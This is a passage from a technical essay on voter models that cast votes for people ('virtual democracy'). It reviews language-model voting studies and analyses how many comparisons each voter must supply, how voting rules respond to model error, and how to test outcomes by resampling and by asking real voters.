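Their simulation, however, rules out two important sources of shared error. Every simulated voter has a linear utility function, which is the form the delegates fit, and the delegates see every feature that affects a voter's utility. The results are therefore a best case. The measure of whether delegates preserve the outcome is also generous. It counts a match with either the full-turnout result or the result without the absent voters, so delegates could score well without ever changing the result.

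### Language models that vote for everyone

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested language models on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In the study, first published in 2024 with Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo, 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from a set of 67 from the main candidates' programmes. After further training on data from half of the participants, the most accurate model predicted 76.7% of the other half's choices from their demographic details alone.

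With the settings used in the study, a model assigns the same vote to any two people with the same demographic profile, so any error it makes about that profile applies to all of them. All six language models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for college-educated people than for others, even after the training data was balanced.

Combining the language models didn't help much either. When Gudiño-Rosero used the models' majority prediction to estimate the group's preferences, the result was no better than with a single model. If six models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority prediction would be right about 84% of the time, so the models probably make many of the same mistakes, or all lack the same information about the participants.

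Imperfect predictions can be useful when the alternative is a tiny sample. Gudiño-Rosero scored each policy by the share of its comparisons it won, a measure similar to Borda count. The answers of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding a language model's predictions for some of the missing participants raised this to about 75%. The gain was much smaller when the sample included a quarter of the participants. A system that already has a model of every voter should instead be compared with the voters' own preferences, and shared errors matter more in that comparison.

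*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison for 180 students who had voted on 24 city projects in Zurich. GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 each cast 180 votes, and the paper compared the resulting order of the projects with the students' order using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The last column converts τ to the approximate share of project pairs in the wrong order.

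| Voters | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without personal descriptions | 0.39 | 31% |
| GPT-4 with personal descriptions | 0.54 | 23% |
| LLaMA-2 without personal descriptions | −0.04 | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 with personal descriptions | 0.12 | 44% |

The personal descriptions came from the students' own survey answers about their districts and interests. Without them, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, a leaning the students didn't have. Adding the descriptions reduced this shared error but introduced another, because GPT-4 then relied too heavily on the stated interests. The students often voted for projects outside their own district or favourite category, and the simulated voters did so less often.

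Random variation in individual ballots can't remove a leaning that they all share. Yang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, from 1 to 1.5. This made the votes look more like those of a varied group, as the average difference between two ballots rose from 0.44 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it didn't improve the result, and τ fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.37.

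The order of the projects in the prompt also affected the votes. When Yang and colleagues reversed the list, LLaMA-2's collective ranking had a τ of −0.2 with its original ranking, meaning that more than half the pairs switched order. If every simulated voter sees the same list, any error caused by its order is shared. Shuffling the list separately for each voter should make much of that error independent, so more of it averages out, but shuffling would not reduce a preference for transport.

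Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, compared how ballots from language models affect voting rules. They simulated 363 elections using data from US presidential elections and a 2023 vote on city projects in Aarau, Switzerland. Each language model received a description of a real voter and filled in a ballot for that person. Majumdar and colleagues then measured how many of the pairwise preferences on the human ballot also appeared on the simulated one.

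The average match was 84.5% for the two-candidate US elections. It fell to 28% for a survey with five projects and to 5.7% for the actual Aarau vote, which had 33 projects. A conventional machine-learning model did slightly better than the language models. These language models are small or several generations old, so newer ones may predict individual ballots better.

The collective results matched much better than the individual ballots, but the match depended on the rule. Majumdar and colleagues tested three rules for choosing city projects:

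- Utilitarian greedy funds the most popular projects until the money runs out.
- Equal shares gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project when its supporters can pay for it from their shares.
- Phragmén's rule also aims to represent groups in proportion to their size.

Majumdar and colleagues report that for equal shares and Phragmén's rule, the winners from simulated ballots matched the winners from human ballots by 69.9% on average, 31.6% higher than for utilitarian greedy. Equal shares funds more projects, which explains part of the difference. When they counted only as many winners as utilitarian greedy had, the match was still 22.8% higher.

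They also used language models to vote on behalf of people likely to abstain. Equal shares and Phragmén's rule recovered on average 7.5% more of the result lost to low turnout than utilitarian greedy did. Recovery is measured against leaving those people out, and improving on that is easier than matching their real votes.

The voting rule can therefore make a large difference even when the individual ballots are poor. But Majumdar and colleagues attribute the stability of equal shares partly to cheap projects, which need very little support to win and so keep winning when the ballots change. In the Aarau vote, equal shares kept 84% of its winners with 80% of the voters missing. It may resist bad predictions partly because it responds less to ballots in general. The experiments didn't test Borda count, Copeland's method or Kemeny's rule on rankings, so they can't show which of those would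 work best with language-model ballots.

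## How many comparisons each voter must supply

Kahng and colleagues take the accuracy of the voter models as given and do not prove a minimum number of comparisons for reaching it. A designer can work from the number of comparisons to the score gap that Borda count needs. The number of comparisons limits the error in a voter's estimated weights, and that error determines how often her model misorders two recipients. The share of misordered pairs gives the noise parameter φ, which gives the score gap.

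### From answers to errors in utility

The calculation is simplest for the Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to the Thurstone–Mosteller model that the food system uses. If a voter's typical utility for x exceeds her typical utility for y by Δ, measured in logits, she picks x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). She therefore picks the better recipient 73% of the time when the two are one logit apart and 88% of the time when they are two logits apart.

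A voter's answer gives the most information about the weights when it is hardest to predict. The Fisher information from a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the voter prefers the first option. This product is largest, at ¼, when the voter is equally likely to prefer either option.

Suppose a model has d features, scaled so that the differences between the two recipients in a question have variance 1 on each feature and are uncorrelated. After k comparisons, the information about each weight is at most k/4, so the variance of each estimated weight is at least about 4/k. The estimated utility difference between two recipients adds up d weights, each multiplied by a feature difference, and each contributes 4/k on average. The typical error in a utility difference is therefore at best

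√(4d/k).

The next table applies this to seven features and two recipients one logit apart, assuming that the error is normally distributed.

| Comparisons (k) | Typical error, in logits | Chance of misordering the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.41 | 24% |
| 25 | 1.06 | 17% |
| 50 | 0.75 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.53 | 3% |
| 200 | 0.37 | 0.4% |

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, so a pair half a logit apart is as hard to order after 100 comparisons as a pair one logit apart after 25. Shah and Wainwright proved a result of the same form for a single ranking, where the number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected.

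Using fewer features also reduces the number of comparisons each voter must supply. A model with four features has about the same error after 14 comparisons as a model with seven features after 25. But if voters care about the features that the designer drops, the omission causes an error common to all the voters' models.

The formula is too optimistic for small k. With seven features and 14 comparisons, exactly half of the possible answer patterns can be fitted perfectly by some set of weights. For these patterns, maximum likelihood has no finite solution, because doubling the weights always makes the same answers more probable. The share falls to about 1% with 25 comparisons, but voters don't answer at random, and those with clear preferences are much more likely to produce such a pattern. The row for 14 comparisons is best read as a warning that 14 are too few.

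The formula also assumes that every question is a toss-up. If a voter would answer a question the same way nine times out of ten, her answer carries only 36% as much information as the answer to a toss-up. Finally, the formula leaves out errors that come from a missing feature or the wrong functional form in the model.

### From errors in utility to score gaps

To get from one pair to a whole ranking, we need to know how far apart a voter's utilities usually are. Suppose the utility difference between two random recipients is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 logits. A seven-feature model fitted to 100 random comparisons would predict about 90% of new answers, close to the figure Kahng and colleagues give. Such a voter clearly prefers one recipient in most random comparisons, so the average answer provides only about a quarter of the information assumed in the best-case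 formula.

| Comparisons per voter | New answers predicted | Pairs misordered | φ for 380 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88.7% | 7.2% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 89.9% | 5.1% | 0.91 |
| 200 | 90.5% | 3.6% | 0.88 |
| 400 | 90.8% | 2.6% | 0.83 |

As the number of comparisons rises from 50 to 400, the share of misordered pairs falls by almost two thirds, but measured accuracy rises by only two percentage points. Even a perfect model would predict about 91% of this voter's answers, because she answers close questions inconsistently. A designer who stops collecting data when measured accuracy levels off could therefore stop much too early.

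The φ of 0.954 used so far for the food system was calculated as if every wrong prediction were the model's fault. If a linear model describes the voters correctly, most of those wrong predictions come from the voters' own inconsistency, and φ is closer to 0.91. If the linear model is partly wrong, the right figure is between the two.

The next table shows what these values of φ require for each voting rule, using the Chernoff bound for Borda count with a 1% chance of a flip. The two columns for unlimited voters show the gap and the majority that are safe when there is no random scatter.

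| Comparisons per voter | Borda gap, 23 voters | Borda gap, 100 voters | Borda gap, unlimited voters | Safe majority, unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54 points | 40 points | 29 points | 97% |
| 100 | 38 | 28 | 20 | 96% |
| 200 | 27 | 20 | 14 | 94% |
| 400 | 19 | 14 | 10 | 92% |

The Borda gap halves each time the number of comparisons per voter quadruples, while the safe majority hardly changes. With 23 equally weighted voters and 100 comparisons each, the gap is about a tenth of the possible range of 379 points.

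The difference is clearest in a single profile, such as the earlier example, where 16 of 23 voters rank a food pantry first and a shelter second, and the other seven rank the pantry last. In a large electorate with the same split, after 100 comparisons per voter, Borda count reverses the pantry's order only relative to recipients whose scores are within about four points of its own. The pantry keeps its majority over the shelter only if φ is below 0.39, which would take about 23,000 comparisons per voter. No one will answer that many, so collecting more data is not a practical remedy for majority rules on a profile like this.

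If the models are more accurate at the top of the list than Mallows noise implies, both rules need fewer comparisons to get the top right, and the majority preference between the pantry and the shelter is less difficult to determine than it appears here.

### More voters or more comparisons

Noothigattu and colleagues simulated how the number of comparisons affects the outcome of a vote. They gave each simulated voter a set of true weights, generated noisy answers from those weights, and fitted a model to the answers. They then checked how often Borda count picked the same winner with the learned weights as with the true ones. The basic setting had 20 voters, 10 features and five alternatives.

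| Setting | Same winner, 30 comparisons per voter | Same winner, 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| Basic setting | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| Three alternatives | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

In the basic setting, going from 30 to 100 comparisons per voter cuts the share of wrong winners from 15.7% to 7.6%, a factor of 2.1. If errors fell with the square root of the number of comparisons, the factor would be 1.8. Doubling the number of features raises the share of wrong winners by 55 to 62%, where the square root would give 41%. Square-root scaling is therefore roughly right, but it slightly underestimates the errors of models with many features and few comparisons. The simulation is a favourable case, because the simulated voters follow exactly the kind of model being fitted.

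Doubling the number of voters reduces the share of wrong winners by about a third. In this range, that share depends mostly on the total number of answers, so doubling the number of comparisons each voter supplies has nearly the same effect.

That exchange stops working in larger electorates. Noise in each ballot moves alternatives towards the middle of the ranking, and adding more ballots does not correct this. In the table of score gaps, 23 voters with 400 comparisons each need a gap of 19 points, while an unlimited number of voters with 100 comparisons each need 20. A system with a few dozen voters gains from recruiting more people, but one with several hundred gains more from longer questionnaires.

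Adding voters also changes the group being studied. If only the original 23 people's views should count, adding another 77 gives a more precise estimate of what a different group wants.

Voters with more weight should answer more questions. For a fixed total number of answers, random error in the weighted result is smallest when each voter's number of answers is proportional to her weight. In the food system, an employee with about 15% of the vote would then answer about eight times as many questions as a donor with less than 2%. In practice, this means at least making sure that the employees answer all their questions.

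### Choosing the questions

Active learning can reduce the number of comparisons a voter must supply by using her earlier answers to select comparisons that are hard to predict with the current model. For the simulated voter with a spread of 6 logits, a comparison she is equally likely to answer either way provides about four times as much information as a random one, so 25 perfectly chosen comparisons could in principle replace 100 random ones. Real savings will be smaller, because close comparisons can't be identified until her preferences are roughly known.

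In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested when these savings disappear. They simulated people answering moral questions and compared two active learning methods with choosing questions at random.

When a simulated person was inconsistent only on close questions, the better of the two methods, a Bayesian one, still learned faster than random questioning. When the person's weights varied from answer to answer, active learning helped only if the variation was small. If the weights changed drastically after the first questions and there were many features, neither method did better than random questioning, and sometimes they did worse, because they chose later questions using answers that no longer applied. They also lost their advantage when the fitted model was badly wrong, for instance when it was linear but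 the person followed a decision tree.

Active learning is therefore safest when the model has few features and has already passed a test on random questions. The survey still needs some random questions, because a designer can't measure accuracy on near toss-ups alone.

For a single important decision, a group might skip the models and question the voters directly. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) studies a procedure that asks voters one at a time for their next favourite alternative and stops once the winner is certain. The paper examines the worst-case ratio of the number of questions asked to the smallest number that would have been enough in hindsight.

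One procedure for Borda count has a ratio that grows no faster than the square root of the number of alternatives. For any rule that always elects an alternative that beats every other head-to-head, including Copeland's method and Kemeny's rule, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of alternatives. One reason Borda count can require fewer questions is that a voter who has already named every alternative that could still win doesn't need to be asked anything more.

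Their voters answer without error, so the result concerns the length of the questionnaire and does not directly apply to noisy models. It does give another reason, besides stability, to expect majority rules to need more data.

### Answers that change from one day to the next

All these calculations treat a voter's weights as fixed and her inconsistency as random. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by asking people which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled.

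In the larger of their two studies, the 52 participants were over 99% consistent on the three questions where nearly everyone agreed. On the three controversial questions, they departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14% of the time. At that rate, two of a person's answers to the same controversial question will differ about a fifth of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any of the six questions.

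Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers. Participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in less than 2% of cases. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Consistency was lowest when a participant's estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores, as a random utility model predicts.

The close questions that reveal most about a person's weights are also the ones she answers least reliably, which Boerstler and colleagues see as a difficulty. Under a random utility model, this unreliability requires no extra comparisons, because the information formula already accounts for random answers to toss-ups and still ranks toss-ups as the most useful questions. The difficulty is real if her weights change between sessions, because more answers from one day then give a more precise estimate of that day's weights only.

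Some of their evidence suggests that weights change. They fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice, across all possible pairs of patients. The table gives the averages for random forests, which are flexible models built from many decision trees.

| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
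| Two sessions of one simulated person who follows a fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Two sessions of one real participant | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different participants | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Models of a perfectly consistent person still disagree on more than 11% of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to determine her rule precisely. This lack of data accounts for over half of the disagreement between a real participant's sessions. The rest comes from inconsistent answers, changing weights or both, and this comparison can't separate them.

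In the table, people agree with themselves only slightly more than with one another, but the gap would be wider if both comparisons used equal amounts of data. The models for different participants used all of each person's sessions, so they contain less error than the models for single sessions.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), makes it more plausible that weights change, at least for some people. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked similar questions with eight features and analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions. Average inconsistency ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the question. Models from different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

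Participants varied widely around this average. About 150 were unstable both in their answers and in their fitted models, and their individual models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than those of the roughly 150 who were stable in both. The error of the unstable participants' models also rose with the number of questions since training in three of the four sessions that Keswani, Cousins and colleagues used for the test, and the rise narrowly missed statistical significance in the fourth. Other participants changed in a more orderly way and came to rely on fewer features.

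When a voter's weights shift from day to day, spreading her questions over several days reduces the error in her estimated model. Suppose the shifts move a utility difference by 0.5 logits, and she answers 100 ideal questions about seven features. If she answers them all on one day, the typical error is 0.73 logits, and her model misorders a pair one logit apart about 8% of the time. Asking more questions that day could not bring the error below 0.5. If she instead answers 25 questions on each of four days, the daily shifts partly cancel, the error falls to 0.59, and the chance of misordering falls to about 4%.

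Spreading the questions out assumes that the shifts are noise around a stable view. If a voter has thought about the problem and changed her mind, averaging her old and new answers produces a model that fits neither view. A designer can't tell noise from a change of mind by looking at her choices alone, so he has to ask her why she answered differently, or show her both answers and let her decide. Some of the inconsistency may also be specific to these studies, whose participants had no stake in how the kidneys were allocated. The food system's voters know the work and might answer more consistently.

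### Pooling when answers are few

When voters won't answer 100 questions, each voter's model can also draw on other voters' answers. Noothigattu and colleagues report that follow-up work on the Moral Machine, the website that collected the self-driving car data, improved predictions by assuming that all the voters' weights come from a common distribution. Each voter's estimate then combines her own answers with the group average.

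The right compromise depends on how much voters differ. If the voters' true utility differences for a pair vary with variance v, and a voter's own estimate has error variance 4d/k, the best weight on her own estimate is

v / (v + 4d/k).

With seven features and v = 1, this weight is one third after 14 comparisons and 78% after 100. Pooling reduces the typical error from 1.41 to 0.82 logits after 14 comparisons, but only from 0.53 to 0.47 after 100. It is therefore most useful when a voter has supplied few comparisons.

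Pooling can also cause shared error, as in the earlier example where 60 voters prefer A by 1 unit and 40 prefer B by 3. With two thirds of the weight on the group average, all 100 models ranked B above A. The formula would give the average less weight, because voters who disagree this strongly have a v of about 3.8. With 14 ideal comparisons, each voter's own answers would get about two thirds of the weight, and the models of the 60 would on average still rank A above B. A system that pools should therefore estimate the spread of opinion on each feature from the data, instead of using a fixed weight for everyone.

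Using one model for the whole group is a cruder approach. In the larger kidney study, a language model (GPT-2) trained on half of everyone's answers predicted individuals less well than their own models did, in every category of participant. But each participant had supplied at least 180 answers, more than enough for an individual model, so the result is weak evidence about voters who supply only 14.

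### Merging all the models into one

The Moral Machine is the extreme case of few answers and many voters. Its data contain 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. In every question, a car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups, and the respondent chooses which. Each outcome has 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the number of victims of each of 20 types (such as girl, female doctor or dog), and the total number of victims.

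A typical voter thus gives fewer answers than her model has weights. As long as her questions don't duplicate one another, some set of weights fits any answers she could give. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few for accurate individual models, and point to the common distribution of weights as a remedy. They also expect merging and aggregation to cancel much of the noise from visitors who are poorly informed or spend too little time on the questions.

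Averaging all the voters' weights merges their models into one. This provably gives the single Thurstone-Mosteller model whose utilities are closest to the average of the voters' utilities. The car then needs only this model to pick the outcome with the highest typical utility.

The justification for skipping the vote rests on swap dominance. Alternative a swap-dominates b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. In the following profile, A swap-dominates B.

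| Ranking with A above B | Share of voters | Same ranking with A and B exchanged | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30% | B, A, C | 20% |
| A, C, B | 20% | B, C, A | 10% |
| C, A, B | 12% | C, B, A | 8% |

A rule is monotonic if moving an alternative up on some ballots never hurts it, and neutral if it treats all alternatives alike. Suppose a rule with both properties chose B but not A in this profile. Exchanging A and B on the surplus ballots in each row (10%, 10% and 4% of voters) raises B and lowers A, so by monotonicity B must still win and A must still lose. But the new profile is the old one with the names A and B exchanged, so by neutrality A must win and B must lose. This is a contradiction, so no such rule can choose B without also choosing A.

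A Thurstone-Mosteller model always produces profiles of this kind. If a has a higher typical utility than b, then for any two utility values, a is more likely to draw the higher and b the lower than the reverse, whatever the other alternatives draw. So a swap-dominates b, and the alternative with the highest typical utility swap-dominates all the others. This gives their Theorem 4.1, which holds for the merged model and any set of alternatives. Under every monotonic and neutral rule that ignores who cast which ballot, including Borda count, Copeland's method and plurality, that alternative wins or ties for first.

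Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend the result to two weaker kinds of dominance. Under the first, alternative a dominates b if it beats b head-to-head. Under the second, a dominates b if, for every k, at least as many voters rank a in their top k positions as rank b there. Many rules again choose the same winner when a single model of a suitable kind generates the rankings.

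On ordinary profiles the two kinds of dominance can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, two voters rank a, b, c and one ranks b, c, a. A majority prefers a to b, but b is in the top two on all three ballots and a on only two. The profile in Theorem 2, where Borda count and the majority rules disagree, has the same structure. The rules agree after merging because merging removes the disagreement between voters that makes the rules differ.

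Merging mainly loses that disagreement. In the earlier example, 60 voters prefer A by 1 unit and 40 prefer B by 3. Under the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the 60 would choose A 84% of the time and the 40 almost never would, so A wins a vote among the individual models by 50.5% to 49.5%. But the average utility difference is 0.6 in favour of B, so the merged model gives A only 27%. Every reasonable voting rule is majority rule when there are two alternatives, yet the merged system picks B. It in effect replaces voting with a sum of utilities, in which voters with larger weights count for more.

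A voter can have large estimated weights without having strong feelings. When some set of weights fits all of a voter's answers perfectly, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, so their final size depends on when the fitting procedure stops. Unless the procedure limits the size of the weights, voters with few answers could dominate the average by accident. Averaging across 1.3 million people cancels random errors in the direction of the weights, but it wouldn't cancel this kind of error.

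In tests by Noothigattu and colleagues, the merged model usually picked the same winner as Borda count on the individual models. With simulated voters whose true weights were known, the two methods agreed in up to 93.9% of cases with five alternatives. The figure rose to 96.2% with three alternatives. On 3,000 test decisions from the Moral Machine data, they agreed 98.2% of the time with two alternatives and 95.1% with ten.

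The simulated voters' weights all scatter around a common average, so these tests don't include the kind of opposing camps that would make merging fail. The test on real data compares two ways of combining the same learned models, so any errors in those models affect both methods. It shows that merging adds few errors to a system built on 14 answers per person, but it doesn't show how many errors the system already had.

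## Testing the outcome and choosing a rule

Theoretical bounds on stability depend on assumptions about noise that may not hold for a particular system. A designer who has the voters' comparisons can also measure stability directly, by refitting the voter models on resampled comparisons and counting how often the outcome changes. Comparing the vote among the models with a vote among the people takes more work, but it catches errors that resampling can't.

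### Resampling the comparisons

The bootstrap, a standard statistical technique, imitates new data by drawing from the existing data with replacement. If a voter answered 100 comparisons, each resample draws 100 of them at random, so some appear more than once and about 37 are left out. A model fitted to the resample differs from the original model roughly as much as a model fitted to 100 fresh answers would.

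For a system like the one for food donations, the procedure is:

1. Take a set of past decisions, say 200 donations, each with the recipients that were eligible at the time.
2. Resample every voter's comparisons separately and refit her model.
3. Rank the recipients for all 200 donations with the refitted models, and apply each candidate rule.
4. Compare each result with the same rule's result on the original models. Record whether the winner changed, which recipients entered or left the shortlist, and which pairs flipped.
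5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times.

With 1,000 resamples, a flip rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* suggests that fewer are often enough, since its results hardly changed when it used 4,000 noisy copies of an election at each noise level instead of 500. At five seconds per donation, 1,000 resamples of 200 donations would take about 12 days on one machine, so a first test should be smaller.

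The designer should run each set of refitted models on all the donations, because an error in a model's weights carries over from one donation to the next. The designer can then see whether the same organisation keeps dropping off the shortlist, which matters more to that organisation than a changed result on one donation.

Studies of elections sometimes resample the voters instead. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) does this 1,000 times with Scottish local elections to see how much its fairness measures vary for several voting rules. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) looks at elections in which the voters can be split into two groups so that a candidate wins in each group but loses when the groups vote together. The ballots in a 2023 Minneapolis council race can be split this way, but few resamples of them can, so the paradox there depends on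 small details of the vote.

Resampling voters shows how much the outcome depends on who took part. In virtual democracy the voters are usually fixed, so each resample should keep all of them and redraw only their answers. A consultation whose participants stand in for a larger public needs resampling of both voters and answers.

### A small example

The following example uses invented data for five equally weighted voters and four recipients. Each voter's model has one close pair of recipients, whose order reverses in 20% of refits.

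| Voter | Ranking from the original model | Pair that swaps in 20% of refits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A and B |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | A and B |
| 3 | A, C, B, D | A and C |
| 4 | B, C, D, A | B and C |
| 5 | D, B, C, A | B and C |

On the original models, Borda count ranks B first with 10 points, then A with 9, C with 7 and D with 4. Recipient A beats each of the others three votes to two, B beats C and D four to one, and C beats D four to one. Copeland's method and Kemeny's rule therefore both rank the recipients A, B, C, D.

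The five models vary independently, which gives only 32 combinations, few enough to compute the exact frequencies. The calculation breaks ties at random.

| Change from the rule's original result | Borda count | Copeland | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different winner | 13.6% | 44.3% | 43.0% |
| Different shortlist of two | 25.2% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| A and B flip | 10.5% | 41.6% | 41.1% |
| A and C flip | 24.2% | 14.4% | 14.9% |
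| B and C flip | 5.4% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| D flips with any other | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Borda count has by far the most stable winner, but the two majority rules have a more stable shortlist. A single swap in voter 1's or voter 2's model reverses the majority between A and B, while under Borda count the same swap increases B's lead. The majority between A and C changes only if voter 3's model changes, but under Borda count a swap in any of the five models narrows the gap between A and C.

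Copeland's method and Kemeny's rule differ only when the majorities form a cycle, which happens in 13% of cases. Copeland's method then gives A, B and C two wins each, so their order is random. Kemeny's rule also uses the size of the majorities, so it more often keeps B above C.

### Setting a margin

The next step is to plot the flip rate against the margin that the rule uses. For Borda count, this is the score gap, as in the simulations by Kahng and colleagues. For Copeland's method, it is the difference in wins. A recipient can have many wins that all rest on narrow majorities, so the designer should also plot the majority for each pair. For Kemeny's rule, the margin is the number of extra disagreements in the best ranking that reverses the pair. In the example, putting B above A takes one extra disagreement, and putting C above B takes three.

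These margins have different units, so comparing the curves directly is not very informative. It is fairer to fix an acceptable flip rate, such as 5%, and compare the share of real decisions each rule can settle at that rate.

The decision margin is then the smallest gap above which the flip rate stays acceptable, and the system treats any smaller gap as a tie. Because the margin is based on an average, it can misjudge a particular decision. In the example, A and C are two points apart under Borda count and A and B only one, yet A and C flip more than twice as often. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) reports the same problem in simulated elections with 100 voters and 10 candidates. The lead over the runner-up predicts robustness better for Borda count than for plurality, but Borda winners who lead by less than 10 points can be either quite robust or very sensitive to random swaps. When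 there is time, it is better to resample the particular decision and use its own flip rate.

Real results can be fragile too. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* finds Formula One seasons in which the original champion has a 22% chance of losing the title after an average total of five random swaps between neighbouring drivers across all the races. It lists recounts, audits, further discussion and collecting more votes as possible responses to close elections.

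A food donation can't wait for most of these. The simplest response is to show the dispatcher every recipient within the margin of twelfth place. For 23 voters with 100 comparisons each, the theoretical bound gives a margin of 38 points. If neighbouring recipients are one point apart, the list grows from 12 recipients to 50. A list that long isn't much help, and it again lets dispatchers choose whichever recipient is convenient. A margin measured by resampling should be smaller than the theoretical bound. The system could also rotate among tied recipients, so that a small error in the weights doesn't always exclude the same organisation.

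### What resampling can't detect

Resampling measures how much the fitted models would vary with different answers, but it does not test whether they have the right form. Every refit of a linear model will miss a preference for medium-sized organisations in much the same way, and a feature missing from the original models will be missing from all the refits.

A worse model can look more stable. Pulling every voter's weights strongly towards the group average makes refits differ less, so the flip rate falls while the shared error grows.

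Resampling also perturbs the estimated profile rather than the true one. In the large electorate where noise reduces A's support against B from 55.6% to 47.6%, adding the same Mallows noise to the predicted ballots gives A an expected 48.3%. With enough voters, B therefore wins in almost every resample, and the designer sees hardly any flips even though B's lead is itself the error.

The usual bootstrap bias correction doesn't help here. It assumes that resampling the predicted ballots changes the result about as much as replacing the true ballots with predicted ones did. Resampling raises A's share by 0.7 points, so the correction would lower the estimate from 47.6% to 46.9%, further from the true 55.6%.

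A flip rate of 5% can understate the chance that a pair is in the wrong order, because resamples scatter around the estimated gap, which may be larger than the true gap by chance. On a list where most true gaps are small, many of the pairs with a 5% flip rate will be close pairs whose gaps were overestimated, so more than 5% of them may be in the wrong order.

### Asking the voters to rank real alternatives

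The most direct test is to have voters rank real recipients themselves, apply the rule to both their rankings and their models' rankings, and compare the two outcomes. The test compares outcomes because the accuracy of individual models is a poor guide to collective results.

A voter can't reliably rank 380 recipients but can rank ten. For each of ten past donations, the designer could choose ten recipients from around the cutoff for voters to rank. If only some voters take part, the designer should compare their collective ranking with that of their own models. Comparing it with the result from all the models would mix prediction errors with real differences between the sample and the other voters.

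The voters should see a full description of each recipient, including facts that the models don't use. If the voters consistently rank recipients with cold storage higher than their models do, it is immediately clear that the models are missing that feature.

Having the voters rank two or three of the lists again a week later shows how much of the disagreement comes from their own inconsistency. A 10% difference between people and models is a good result if the collective ranking changes 8% of its pairs when the same people answer twice, but a poor one if it changes only 2%.

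Ten lists of ten contain 450 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because those on the same list share recipients and voters, and all the lists share the same models. The test is therefore better at detecting a large failure, such as a type of recipient that the models always underrate, than at separating two rules whose flip rates differ by a few percentage points.

### Repairing majority rules

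Majority rules fail under Mallows noise because a model counts as a full vote even when it is barely more accurate than chance. Leaving out models with low confidence about a pair can make the outcome worse. In the earlier example, where 16 of 23 voters narrowly prefer a pantry to a shelter, most of the low-confidence models belong to those 16, so leaving them out would make the other seven voters' choice win.

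Counting probabilities as fractional votes is more promising. Noothigattu and colleagues treat a voter's model as a distribution over rankings, where each ranking's probability is the confidence that it is the voter's own. If a model gives a 60% chance that its voter prefers A to B, it could count as 0.6 of a vote for A and 0.4 for B. When the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that voters prefer A in 60% of the cases where their models give it a 60% chance, A's total equals the expected number of voters who prefer A.

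However, the probabilities have to be calibrated for the particular pair, not only on average across all pairs. In the example with the 55.6% majority, suppose the designer starts by assuming that every true ranking is equally likely. A model that ranks A immediately above B then counts as two thirds of a vote for A, and one that ranks A two places above B counts as 76% of a vote. A's expected total is 48.3%, so B still wins. If the designer instead starts from the two true camps in their true proportions, A's expected total is exactly 55.6%, but this requires already knowing how the voters are split. A pooled model, which learns from everyone's answers how preferences vary across the group, could supply some of this information if it has the right form.

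Another repair corrects the vote for known error rates. Suppose a share h of the models prefer A to B, the models of A's supporters misorder the pair at a rate q₁, and those of B's supporters at a rate q₂. The true share of voters who prefer A is then

(h − q₂) / (1 − q₁ − q₂).

In the same example, h is 10/21, q₁ is 7/21 and q₂ is 5/21, so the formula gives 5/9, the true 55.6%. But if the designer assumes the same error rate below one half for both sides, the correction widens the margin and never changes the winner, so correcting a wrong winner requires knowing how the two sides' error rates differ.

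Asking voters directly about a pair would reveal the two rates, but it would also reveal the majority, so no correction would be needed. The designer would have to estimate the rates from similar pairs, and can't be sure which side each voter is really on.

The correction also magnifies random scatter, by a factor of 2.3 in this example. When φ is 0.954 and everyone ranks the two recipients as neighbours, the factor is about 42. With 1,000 voters, this increases a scatter of 1.6 percentage points in h to 67 points, which makes the corrected share useless. The repair therefore suits large electorates with fairly accurate models. In either case, the designer should check the repaired rule against rankings by real voters before relying on it.

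### Letting consistency pick the rule

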